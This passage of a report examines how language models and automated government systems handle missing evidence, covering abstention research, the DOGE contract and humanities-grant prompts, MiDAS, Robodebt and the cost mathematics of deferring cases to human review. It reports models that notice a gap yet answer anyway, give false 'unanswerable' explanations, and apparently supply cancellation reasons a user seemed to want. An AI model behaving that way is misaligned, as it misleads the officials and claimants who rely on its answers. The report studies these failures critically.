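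The 24% figure comes from prose answers by only two pairs of models, both now old. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in six newer pairs. Its reasoning models usually detected a gap in the task within the first quarter of their working but carried on anyway.

Training that rewards abstention can reverse the damage at least partly. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave four small models (up to 8 billion parameters) further training with a reward that favored correct abstentions and penalized working that continued after the model had spotted the gap. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points. A simpler reward, which counted only right answers and correct abstentions, preserved accuracy just as well.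 They didn't test whether the gain persists in a restricted answer format.

A simpler measure is a prompt that lists the situations in which the model shouldn't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such a prompt made models abstain more often without adding many unnecessary abstentions, but they doubt that it improves how models reason about uncertainty.

### When models choose "unknown" too often

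Models can also choose an "unknown" option in cases they could have decided. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, call this abstention inflation. They gave three models 1,000 logic problems, each with a set of facts and a conclusion that was definitely true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third choice cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, from about 79% to 60%, and the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems. In the worst case, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on one of the two problem sets fell from 62% to 23%.

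When Ling and colleagues replaced the option "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. They infer that models imitate abstention without being uncertain. However, one model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. A person choosing between "true", "false" and "cerulean" might guess the same, so the result mainly shows that models can work out what a spare option is for.

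In a second, more telling experiment, Ling and colleagues took the problems on which the models had abstained and posed them again without the third option. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. They would get that score by solving about a third of the problems and guessing on the rest. On that estimate, many of the abstentions were needless, but in most cases the model would have been guessing. The models' explanations for abstaining were almost always that the problem was unanswerable, which was false every time. An official who reads "cannot be determined from the file" next to an abstention therefore shouldn't assume that the file lacks the answer.

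Ling and colleagues count an abstention as a wrong answer, so the drop in accuracy also looks different under selective prediction, which counts abstentions separately from errors. Their averages imply that the error rate among the problems the models answered fell from about 21% to 9%. For every 100 problems, the third option removed about 20 right answers and prevented about 15 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 point and an error loses *L* points, the option is worth having when 15*L* is greater than 20, so an error has to be at least 1.3 or 1.4 times as bad as a right answer is good. Many offices would say that a wrongful termination of benefits easily meets that condition.

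The effect varied by task and model. Adding an "Unknown" option hardly changed the results on four sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about science, medicine or general knowledge. Among open models of different sizes, the larger instruction-trained ones abstained less on the logic problems. The models chose "Unknown" far more often on problems that had no answer than on solvable ones, so they weren't choosing it regardless of the problem.

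### Does the model notice when every option is wrong?

The newest results come from *ArcticAbstain*, a benchmark released in October 2026. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic, using software to generate and check the options. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering", and another with a fourth wrong answer in place of the right one. An office form could also leave out the right answer, for example by listing only "employed" and "unemployed" when the claimant is a full-time carer.

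| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
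| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

When the options included the correct answer, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Removing that answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Fable 5.1. How often a model abstained depended far more on the model than on whether the question had a valid answer.

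High abstention did go with higher accuracy on the questions answered. Judging from the reported scores, when the right answer was listed, Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with about 58% for Sol, which answered nearly everything.

Some of the small changes may reflect hard questions, because a model that can't identify the right answer also can't detect its removal. Difficulty doesn't explain Sol's results, though. Sol picked the right answer in about 58% of cases, too many for guesswork alone, and when that answer was removed, it nearly always picked a wrong one instead. Astra picked the right answer in about 34% of cases, and removing that answer raised its abstention rate by only 11 percentage points. These figures depend on the quality of the questions, which no Arctic scientist has checked.

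Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, controlled for ignorance more directly by counting only mathematics questions that a model had answered correctly in every one of several runs. They then deleted the right option, told the model that there might be no valid option and that it should abstain in that case, and deducted a point for a wrong choice. GPT-5 still picked an invalid option on 10% of the questions it had reliably solved, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%, and GPT-4.1-nano on 45%.

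Changing the stated penalty from half a point to two points hardly affected these rates. Both penalties were mild compared with the four points for a right answer. As before, answering raises the expected score whenever 4*p* exceeds *L*(1 − *p*), so the confidence needed rises only from 11% to 33%. But a model that has worked out the answer and can't find it on the list should have almost no confidence in the listed options, and should abstain at any of these penalties. Telling the models that the list might contain no valid option helped more. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, invalid choices fell to 9%, from 31% when the prompt mentioned only the penalty.

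### Testing complete and incomplete files together

An office that adds an "unknown" option can't assume that the model will use it, or use it on the right cases. The office needs to test the model on files that contain enough evidence to decide and on files that don't.

Suppose an office tests two models on 100 incomplete files and 100 complete ones. On the incomplete files, the first model abstains 65 times and the second 60, so the first looks slightly safer. On the complete files, the first abstains 60 times and the second 5. The first model abstains at almost the same rate whether or not the file is complete, so it would needlessly send more than half of the complete files to officials. If the office had tested only incomplete files, it would have bought the first model.

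The office can easily reproduce the paired design of *ArcticAbstain* with real records. It can take closed cases whose outcome it has verified, copy each one and delete from the copy the document that settled the case. The remaining evidence must not be enough to settle the case. Otherwise the model should decide it, and counting that decision as a failure would reward needless abstention.

The office should test the model with the exact schema and decoding software it will run, since GPT-5.5 went from almost never fabricating to fabricating constantly when only the format changed. It should also test each kind of record separately and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Two models sold under the same brand, Astra and Sol, had abstention rates more than 60 points apart on the same questions.

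## What happened when governments used systems with no third outcome?

Governments in the United States, Australia and Britain have ended contracts, grants and benefits using systems that turned weak or missing evidence into decisions against people. Two of these systems were prompts for a language model, and most of the others were fixed rules that compared one database with another. Few were trained classifiers that compare a score with a threshold, but the systems still forced decisions because the people who built them had settled, deliberately or not, which answer a gap in the record would produce.

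### The contract for ceiling lifts

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs has about 76,000 of them. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, worked on the review for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body Trump had created in January. He told ProPublica that he finished the first version of his contract-review tool on his second day.

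The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice. The first time, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second time, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. Both times it received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department had already paid for.

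Lavingia told the model to mark for cancellation anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". A contract was therefore marked for cancellation if its first few pages didn't mention patients, whether it had nothing to do with them or had a relevant clause on page 12. His prompt allowed a third answer, "N/A", but only for modifications to existing contracts.

For one contract, the model's first pass returned "not found" in every field. The second pass reported no evidence of essential medical work, assumed the contract was for administrative support, and marked it "munchable". ProPublica looked up the contract and found that it covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely, at medical centers including three sites in Maryland.

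An "unknown" outcome would probably have caught this error, even without a measure of the model's uncertainty. The first pass had already written "not found" everywhere, so one line of code could have sent the file to a person before the second pass.

Most of the errors that ProPublica describes had other causes. The model also flagged several contracts for internet service at the department's offices. In one case it correctly identified what the contract was for, but flagged it on the grounds that internet service was several layers removed from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it themselves. This was a fair reading of a bad instruction, and because the instruction was clear and the model had the facts, it had no reason to abstain. The prompt also used terms such as "core medical/benefits" without defining them, and it required the model to judge whether prices were reasonable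 without providing any prices for comparison.

An abstention option doesn't catch invented facts either, unless the model can detect them. The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia said department staff later corrected such errors.

The changes made to the prompt are another reason to doubt that an "unknown" option would have lasted long. ProPublica found that the only clarifications made in response to past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one set was probably added after a colleague complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. A team trying to fix too few cancellations may well treat abstentions as errors too.

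Lavingia argues that the tool only produced a list for others to vet. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica, and said no contract ended without human review. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the work a "commonsense precedent". He wrote that contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times, and that the department must have a contingency plan before it cancels any service to veterans that it can't provide itself.

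Some employees described a weaker review and said they couldn't see who made the final decision on a contract. One recalled having just a few hours to defend a service that DOGE wanted to end, and an internal email limited such defences to one sentence of up to 255 characters. The email and the short deadlines date from before Lavingia arrived, so they are only indirect evidence of how staff handled his list.

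The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that the department had canceled at least two dozen of them. One was to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, and another was for blood sample analysis. The department says it ended nearly 600 contracts overall, but it hasn't said which of them the tool influenced. ProPublica doesn't report that the ceiling lift contract was canceled, so the best-known forced decision in this case may have done no harm beyond wrongly flagging the contract.

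### Yes or no on 1,162 humanities grants

In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and archives. Scholarly associations and individual authors sued. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the lawsuits to reconstruct how the grants had been selected.

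In the first stage, which had four outcomes, the endowment's own staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 "low", "medium", "high" or "not applicable" for its connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". They then passed their spreadsheet to two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh.

Fox wanted more grants to terminate, so he turned to those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked whether the grant related "at all" to DEI. The reply had to be under 120 characters and begin with "Yes." or "No.", followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

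A project on how the plastics industry influenced building codes got a yes, and the explanation summarized the project and ended in "#DEI". An edition of surviving Roman laws got a yes because it would help people understand Roman history and law. The restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the digitization of Boston Pops concerts also got a yes. Some of the cancelled projects were more clearly related to DEI, such as a documentary on Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust. The endowment's acting chairman had never asked to terminate the documentary.

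Putting the answer before the explanation may have made matters worse. A language model writes from left to right, so ChatGPT wrote "Yes." before the explanation, which therefore couldn't affect the answer. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had also inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel, and had supplied them. That fits the experiments in which required fields led models to invent content, but the court record contains no test of it. A test could give a model the same descriptions with a definition of DEI, with an "unclear" option, and with both.

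Accounts differ slightly on how many proposals DOGE analyzed with ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported 1,163, of which 1,057 were flagged. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, gives 1,162 in the list of court exhibits it published in March (ACLS, 2026). The lower figure is probably right, because the descriptions occupy rows 2 to 1,163 of Fox's spreadsheet.

In the ruling, McMahon used the figure of 1,057 for all the grants that DOGE marked as DEI and terminated for that reason alone. It may not be a count of ChatGPT's yes answers, because Fox's final lists combined those answers with ratings by the endowment's staff. According to ACLS, he marked every grant that staff had flagged as DEI. ChatGPT answered yes to 91% of the descriptions if all 1,057 came from its answers, and to a smaller share if some came from the staff ratings.

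The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, came closest to acting as a reviewer. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that DOGE should spare any grant whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. DOGE then wrote the termination letters, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the endowment's official system.

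An "unclear" answer would probably have saved few of these grants. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, roughly 420 more than it had marked as DEI, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Cavanaugh confirmed that a yes guaranteed cancellation, but grants marked no had little protection. McDonald's deputy, Adam Wolfson, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they were targeting any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. Abstention helps when the person who receives the doubtful case is free to decide it either way, but here the agency's head had looked at the explanations, found some of them senseless and been overruled.

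The wording of the question probably mattered more than the lack of a third option. A careful reader who had read the whole application might still say that a curriculum for "underserved students" relates "at all" to DEI. Asking whether a grant's main purpose was to promote a defined set of policies would have produced many more noes, even in a yes/no format.

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon answered that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and that nobody could name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Her reasoning doesn't depend on the answer format, so using a prompt with three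 possible answers to pick out disfavored views would have been just as unlawful.

The ruling required the government to withdraw its termination letters but not to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reports that the endowment had begun to restore the grants by June 30. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* lists the authors' suit as ongoing.

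The public might never have learned about the prompt without the litigation. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of its decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. The government produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

### Silence as an admission of fraud in Michigan

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency replaced its thirty-year-old software with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million and treated a claimant's failure to respond as proof of fraud. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article on fraud detection in welfare, describes what followed.

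MiDAS compared the earnings claimants reported with the earnings their employers reported. Employers reported by the quarter and claimants by the week, so MiDAS spread each quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $800 a week for eight weeks, then loses her job and has no income for the last five weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,400, which is about $492 a week when spread over 13 weeks. She truthfully reported no earnings for the last five weeks, but MiDAS would count about $2,460 as income she had hidden.

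When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's account on the agency's website and allowed ten days for a reply. Because MiDAS searched up to six years back, many of these people had long since stopped claiming and had no reason to log in. The agency didn't phone, write or email to tell them to look. If a claimant didn't answer, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded fraud. Much of this account comes from a federal appeals court's summary of the claimants' complaint.

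MiDAS had no outcome for claimants who hadn't seen the questionnaire or had made an honest mistake. A finding of fraud ended a claimant's right to benefits immediately, and the agency demanded repayment of up to four times the original amount, plus interest. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the finding after the deadline. More than 90% of calls to the agency's help line went unanswered.

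Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency accused over 40,000 people of fraud in this way. It took their tax refunds and part of their wages, and more than a thousand of them declared bankruptcy. Its yearly income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, which is unlikely to have made it more willing to find out why people weren't answering. Some claimants reached administrative law judges, one of whom wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter".

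A 2016 review of about 22,000 of the automated findings concluded that 93% were wrong. Gilman attributes this review to the agency, but the appeals court she quotes attributes it to the state's auditor general. The agency later finished checking the rest, and Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of 40,195 findings MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part.

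The lack of a third outcome did more damage in MiDAS than in either DOGE case. MiDAS reached many of its findings because nobody had replied. A "no reply" status that left benefits unchanged until somebody made contact would have stopped those findings from becoming final. An "overpaid by mistake" outcome would have spared other people the penalty, though they would still have been told to repay the money.

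But the 44% error rate in cases that staff handled suggests that a third outcome would have prevented only some of the wrongful findings. If staff had decided the 40,195 automated cases with that error rate, wrongful findings would have fallen from about 34,000 to about 18,000. This is only a rough guide, since the cases that staff handled may have been easier or harder, and "some part" could mean a brief glance. Staff also worked from the same averaged earnings and badly converted records as the software. And after the layoffs, there were hardly any investigators to receive the cases that MiDAS might have passed on.

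Michigan stopped the automated findings in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a class action and the press. In 2017 the legislature required a person to take part in every fraud finding, and the state refunded $20.8 million. One lawsuit settled for $20 million in 2024, and the parties to another agreed to settle for $55 million. Claimants in a third say the agency has broken its promise of human review and still freezes benefits improperly.

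### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used the same arithmetic on annual income. The welfare agency paid benefits according to what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only their income for the year. If the two records didn't match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, often for years long past. If the person didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the software divided the annual income into 26 equal parts and calculated a debt from those.

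A man might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then claim benefits for the second half, when he has no income. His average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat him as if he had earned A$1,000 and not reported it in every fortnight that he was on benefits. In missing-data terms, the average is an imputed value, and it is a good one only for people who earn about the same all year, who rarely need benefits for part of it.

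Before Robodebt, officials had used averages, but they could also get payroll records from employers when a claimant couldn't supply them. Under the scheme, they mostly stopped doing this and left claimants to disprove the debts. Gilman finds the same shift in the burden of proof in Michigan and the Netherlands.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that an averaged income wasn't enough to establish a debt. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

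Of these systems, Robodebt is the one where a proper "undetermined" outcome would most clearly have changed the result. The government could not lawfully raise a debt from the average alone, so when a case lacked fortnightly figures, the agency had to either obtain them or raise no debt. With an "undetermined" outcome, the scheme would have recovered much less money than its designers had promised, which may be why they didn't include one. The request for payslips looked like a third outcome, but if the person didn't respond in time, the agency raised a debt.

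### Departures without returns in Britain

In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), tried to find parents who were still receiving child benefit after moving abroad. Families normally lose the benefit if they are away for more than eight weeks. HMRC used Home Office travel records. If the records showed a departure but no return, HMRC suspended the payments and asked the parent to prove that the family still lived in the country.

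The travel records often lacked the return journey. A family from Northern Ireland might fly out of Belfast for a holiday and come home through Dublin, where the British authorities don't record arrivals. In autumn 2025 the *Guardian* and the Northern Irish news site *The Detail* reported on families who had lost their payments after ordinary holidays. HMRC, which had suspended about 23,500 claims, apologized and began to review them.

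Formally, this system had a third outcome. A suspended claim was neither approved nor refused while HMRC waited for evidence. But the parent received no money during the wait, so for the family a suspension worked like a refusal that they could appeal by post. HMRC then changed the procedure. The travel data are no better and the question to the parent is much the same, but parents now have a month to respond before HMRC stops any payments, so the state rather than the family bears the cost of the wait.

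HMRC could also have looked for a second piece of evidence before it wrote to anyone. As the tax authority, it holds payroll records, and a parent whose British employer pays them every month probably hasn't emigrated. For many of these families, an "undetermined" status could therefore have led to a quick search of those records instead of a letter. Parents who were self-employed or not working would still have needed to reply.

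### How much does the missing outcome explain?

These cases can't show how often forced decisions go wrong. They came to light through lawsuits or journalists' investigations, which are rare when a yes/no system handles gaps sensibly. None of these governments ran the same files through a system both with and without a third outcome.

Michigan's two error rates, 85% for software alone and 44% with some staff involvement, are the closest thing to a comparison. In the child benefit case, the procedure changed while the data stayed roughly the same, but the change came with a public apology and a review of past cases, so any later fall in wrongful suspensions could have several causes.

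The evidence is stronger on where a third outcome can work. In Michigan, Australia and Britain, the agencies lacked a particular piece of information (a reply, a payslip or proof of a return journey) that they or the claimant could often have supplied. The same was true of the ceiling lift contract. Recognizing what was missing would have shown the agencies what to look for next. The humanities grants were different because DOGE had the descriptions it wanted and chose not to open the full applications, which it could have done at any time. Changing the answer format would not have made DOGE read them.

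The Dutch childcare benefit scandal suggests that a third outcome can also fail because of an agency's assumptions about claimants. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that associated low income and ethnic minority background with a higher risk of fraud. The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents and made them repay benefits, often thousands of euros. Parents couldn't find out what evidence was missing from their applications, yet they had to prove their innocence. Gilman quotes a parliamentary inquiry that criticized a "basic attitude of mistrust", which came from an assumption that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

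When a file contains no evidence, the decision depends on how common the official assumes fraud to be, because that assumption takes the place of the actual base rate. An official who believes that 80% of claimants are cheating will find fraud in a blank form as readily as MiDAS did. One who starts from the 21% rate of overpayment in Universal Credit, much of which isn't fraud, would more likely ask for the missing information.

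## When is it better to send a case to a person than to decide it?

Asking a claimant for a missing payslip takes up an official's time and makes the claimant wait, so it's worth doing only if it prevents mistakes that would do more harm than the delay and extra work. The mathematics of this comparison began with machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) weighted each result by its consequences and looked for the system with the lowest expected total weight. A second paper, in 1970, described the best rule for when to reject a character instead of classifying it, now called Chow's rule.

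### Chow's rule for unequal costs

Let η (eta) be the probability that a case is positive. A false positive costs *F*, a false negative costs *N* and a review costs *R*. For now, assume reviewers are always right.

A yes is wrong with probability 1 − η, so its expected cost is *F*(1 − η). A no has an expected cost of *N*η. The review costs *R* whatever the truth is. A yes is at least as cheap as a review when

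$$F(1-\eta) \le R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \eta \ge 1 - \frac{R}{F}$$

and a no is at least as cheap as a review when

$$N\eta \le R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \eta \le \frac{R}{N}$$

Between these two cut-offs the office should defer. There is a gap between them only if *R*/*N* is less than 1 − *R*/*F*, which rearranges to

$$R < \frac{FN}{F+N}$$

The right-hand side is the expected loss from the most doubtful forced decision, which occurs at η = *F*/(*F* + *N*), where yes and no have the same expected loss. If a review incurs a greater loss than this, a forced decision has the lower expected loss in every case.

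Chow's original rule treated both kinds of error alike. If each error has a loss of 1 and each review a loss of *R*, the cut-offs are *R* and 1 − *R*, and deferral makes sense only when *R* is below one half. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) derives the general version, which also allows the loss from a review to differ between the two classes.

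### Stopping a benefit

Suppose an office uses a model to decide whether to stop a benefit of £50 a week. "Positive" means the claimant is ineligible, so a yes stops the payment. A wrong decision takes 20 weeks to correct, so *N*, the harm from a wrong no, is £1,000. The office considers a pound withheld from an eligible claimant, who may then miss the rent, ten times as harmful as a pound paid to an ineligible one, so *F*, the harm from a wrong yes, is £10,000. A review costs £150 in staff time.

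If the model must decide every case, it should stop payment when η is above 10,000/11,000, or about 0.91. If it can defer, it should stop payment when η is above 1 − 150/10,000 = 0.985, continue payment when η is below 150/1,000 = 0.15, and send every case in between for review. Review would be worthwhile for some claimants even if it cost up to £909.

Deferral therefore protects both claimants and the state. A claimant at 0.95, who would lose the benefit under the forced rule, gets a review first. A claimant at 0.60 would keep the benefit under the forced rule, but a reviewer may find that the state is paying in error. A review band centered on 0.50, such as 0.40 to 0.60, would miss the claims around 0.91, where the expected loss from a forced decision is highest.

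A cut-off of 0.985 requires very accurate scores. If claims scored 0.99 are really ineligible only 95% of the time, each automatic stop costs £500 on average, compared with £150 for a review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. But the scores need to be accurate only near the cut-offs. Once the office knows that a probability is above the upper cut-off, the exact probability makes no difference (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020).

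### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now let reviewers wrongly stop payment for 5% of the eligible claimants they see and wrongly continue it for 5% of the ineligible ones. The expected cost of a review becomes

$$150 + 0.05 \times 10{,}000\,(1-\eta) + 0.05 \times 1{,}000\,\eta = 650 - 450\eta$$

An automatic stop is now cheaper than a review above 9,350/9,550, or about 0.98, and continuing payment is cheaper than a review below 650/1,450, or about 0.45. The range in which a review is cheapest has shrunk from 0.15–0.985 to 0.45–0.98.

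Nearly all of the change is at the lower end. If a claimant has a 0.30 probability of being ineligible, leaving the payment alone costs £300 on average, while a review costs £515, mostly because the reviewer might cut off an eligible person. That risk accounts for £350, staff time for £150, and the chance of missing an ineligible person for £15.

The table shows the expected cost per claim when these costs are applied to the thousand invented claims from the start of the report. The score is now the probability that the claimant is ineligible.

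| Score | Claims | Forced answer | With perfect reviewers | With reviewers wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 720 | continue, £50 | continue, £50 | continue, £50 |
| 0.40 | 120 | continue, £400 | review, £150 | continue, £400 |
| 0.60 | 60 | continue, £600 | review, £150 | review, £380 |
| 0.90 | 100 | continue, £900 | review, £150 | review, £245 |
| Total | 1,000 | £210,000 | £78,000 | £131,300 |

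Reviewers who are right 95% of the time still cut the cost by more than a third, but that is only about 60% of what perfect reviewers would save. If they were wrong about 42% of the time on both yes and no cases, the band would disappear and the office should defer nothing. A flat 5% error rate is a simplification, because people probably make more mistakes on the hard cases that a model passes to them. The office has to measure its reviewers' errors before it can set the band.

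### Setting a cap instead of a price

Some offices can't weigh the harm of an error against the burden of a review. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, note that this is hard when the two are measured in different units, as with families who miss their rent and hours of staff time. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, proposed two alternatives. An office can cap the average harm from errors on the cases the model decides, and defer as few cases as that allows. Or it can cap the share of cases it defers, and minimize the average harm from errors on the rest. Chow (1957) had already suggested minimizing the error rate for a given deferral rate.

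Franc and colleagues proved that the two caps and the price all lead to the same class of optimal rules. For each case, the office finds the answer with the lower expected cost. In the benefit example, that cost is the smaller of *F*(1 − η) and *N*η. The office decides the case if the cost is below a cut-off and defers it if the cost is above. It may have to split cases exactly at the cut-off between deciding and deferring, which the proof does by lottery.

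For a given number of deferrals, no rule does better than deferring the claims that would have the highest expected cost if decided. Suppose a rule decides a claim with an expected cost of £600 and defers one with an expected cost of £400. Swapping the two keeps the number of deferrals the same and saves an expected £200. Any rule that decides a claim with a higher expected cost than one it defers can be improved in the same way.

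In the table, an office could price a review at £500, cap the average cost of errors at £100 per decided claim, or cap deferrals at 160 claims. Under any of these rules, it would review only the claims scored 0.60 and 0.90. Setting either cap therefore implies a price for a review. An office that hires staff for only 130 reviews will check all of the claims scored 0.90 and half of those scored 0.60, as if a review cost £600, although it costs £150.

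The three formulations stop giving the same results when the mix of claims changes. Suppose the number of easy claims, those scored 0.05, doubles from 720 to 1,440. The office that uses a price treats every other claim as before. The office that caps the average error cost can now decide all the claims scored 0.60 without review, and even a few of those scored 0.90, because the extra easy claims pull the average down. Some cases would lose their review only because other people's cases were easy. This is a good reason for a public office to prefer a price, or at least to recalculate and check its cut-off whenever the caseload changes.

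An office still has to compare the two kinds of error under either cap. If it caps its plain error rate, it in effect treats cutting off an eligible claimant as no worse than paying an ineligible one.

### Which cases to review first

When there are too few reviewers, the office should start with the cases where a review saves the most. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that these are the cases with scores nearest 0.5 if both errors are equally bad and reviewers are perfect. In the benefit example, an office that followed this rule and had time for 100 reviews would spend them on claims scored 0.40 and 0.60 and prevent about £47,000 of errors. It would prevent £90,000 by reviewing the 100 claims scored 0.90 instead.

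The savings per review fall from £900 to £600, then £400, and finally £50 for the claims scored 0.05, which is less than the £150 of staff time each review costs. Muric and Minton found similar diminishing returns in simulations where most scores were close to 0 or 1, as in their own record-matching systems.

A case that is hard for the model can also be just as hard for people, and then human review achieves little. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, therefore rank cases by the expected human error minus the algorithm's error, and give people the cases where they have the greatest advantage. They tested this on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose damage from diabetes. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the photographs between doctors and the algorithm lowered the overall error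 rate to about 3.5%, even though the algorithm was better on average.

Part of that gain came from putting more than one doctor on the difficult photographs. The doctors had time for this because the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs. A benefits office could do the same by letting the model handle simple wage records and having two officials review a self-employed claimant's accounts. Reviewers also differ in skill and in how much work they can take on. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) accounts for this in fraud detection by dividing cases among all the reviewers at once, within each one's limit, instead of assigning one case at a time.

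### How deferral turns into delay

Pietraszek sets the cap on deferrals at the number of cases reviewers can process divided by the number that arrive. If 1,000 claims come in each week and staff can review 160, the model can defer up to 16%.

This assumes a steady flow of claims. Suppose claims rise by a quarter for ten weeks. The same cut-offs now send 200 claims a week to reviewers who can handle 160, and by the end 400 claims are waiting. When the flow returns to normal, the backlog stays, because new claims take up all the reviewers' time.

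Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on social media, where platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds to choose posts for review. Their alternative sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from leaving it to the model exceeds the delay that reviewing it would add for other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so a post needs a higher expected loss to be sent when the queue is longer.

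If a platform uses only the model or only people, its avoidable losses can grow in proportion to how long posts stay up. Lykouris and Weng proved that under their rule these losses grow only with the square root of that time. Their proof assumes that reviewers are always right. In a public office, the rule would also share a drawback of deciding by lot, because it could treat identical files differently depending on how busy the week was.

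Delay can also create more work. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) models the Missouri call centers that interview applicants for SNAP, the US program that helps poor households buy food. Every applicant needs an interview, so no decision model was choosing whom to send, but the study shows what happens when the human stage is overloaded. People who gave up waiting usually called again because they had no alternative, and each new attempt lengthened the queue.

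One center had 52 staff and received about 2,900 calls on a typical day. By the model's estimate, only about 620 came from people newly seeking benefits, and the rest came from people who were trying again, following up or renewing. Callers who got through had waited almost two hours. Under the standard staffing formula, which assumes that people who hang up never call back, the center would need 125 staff to keep the average wait under one minute. Daw and colleagues estimated that it would need 194. These figures are rough because the court records didn't show who was calling back, and because the model's estimates of the wait for answered calls at this center were off by 27 minutes on average.

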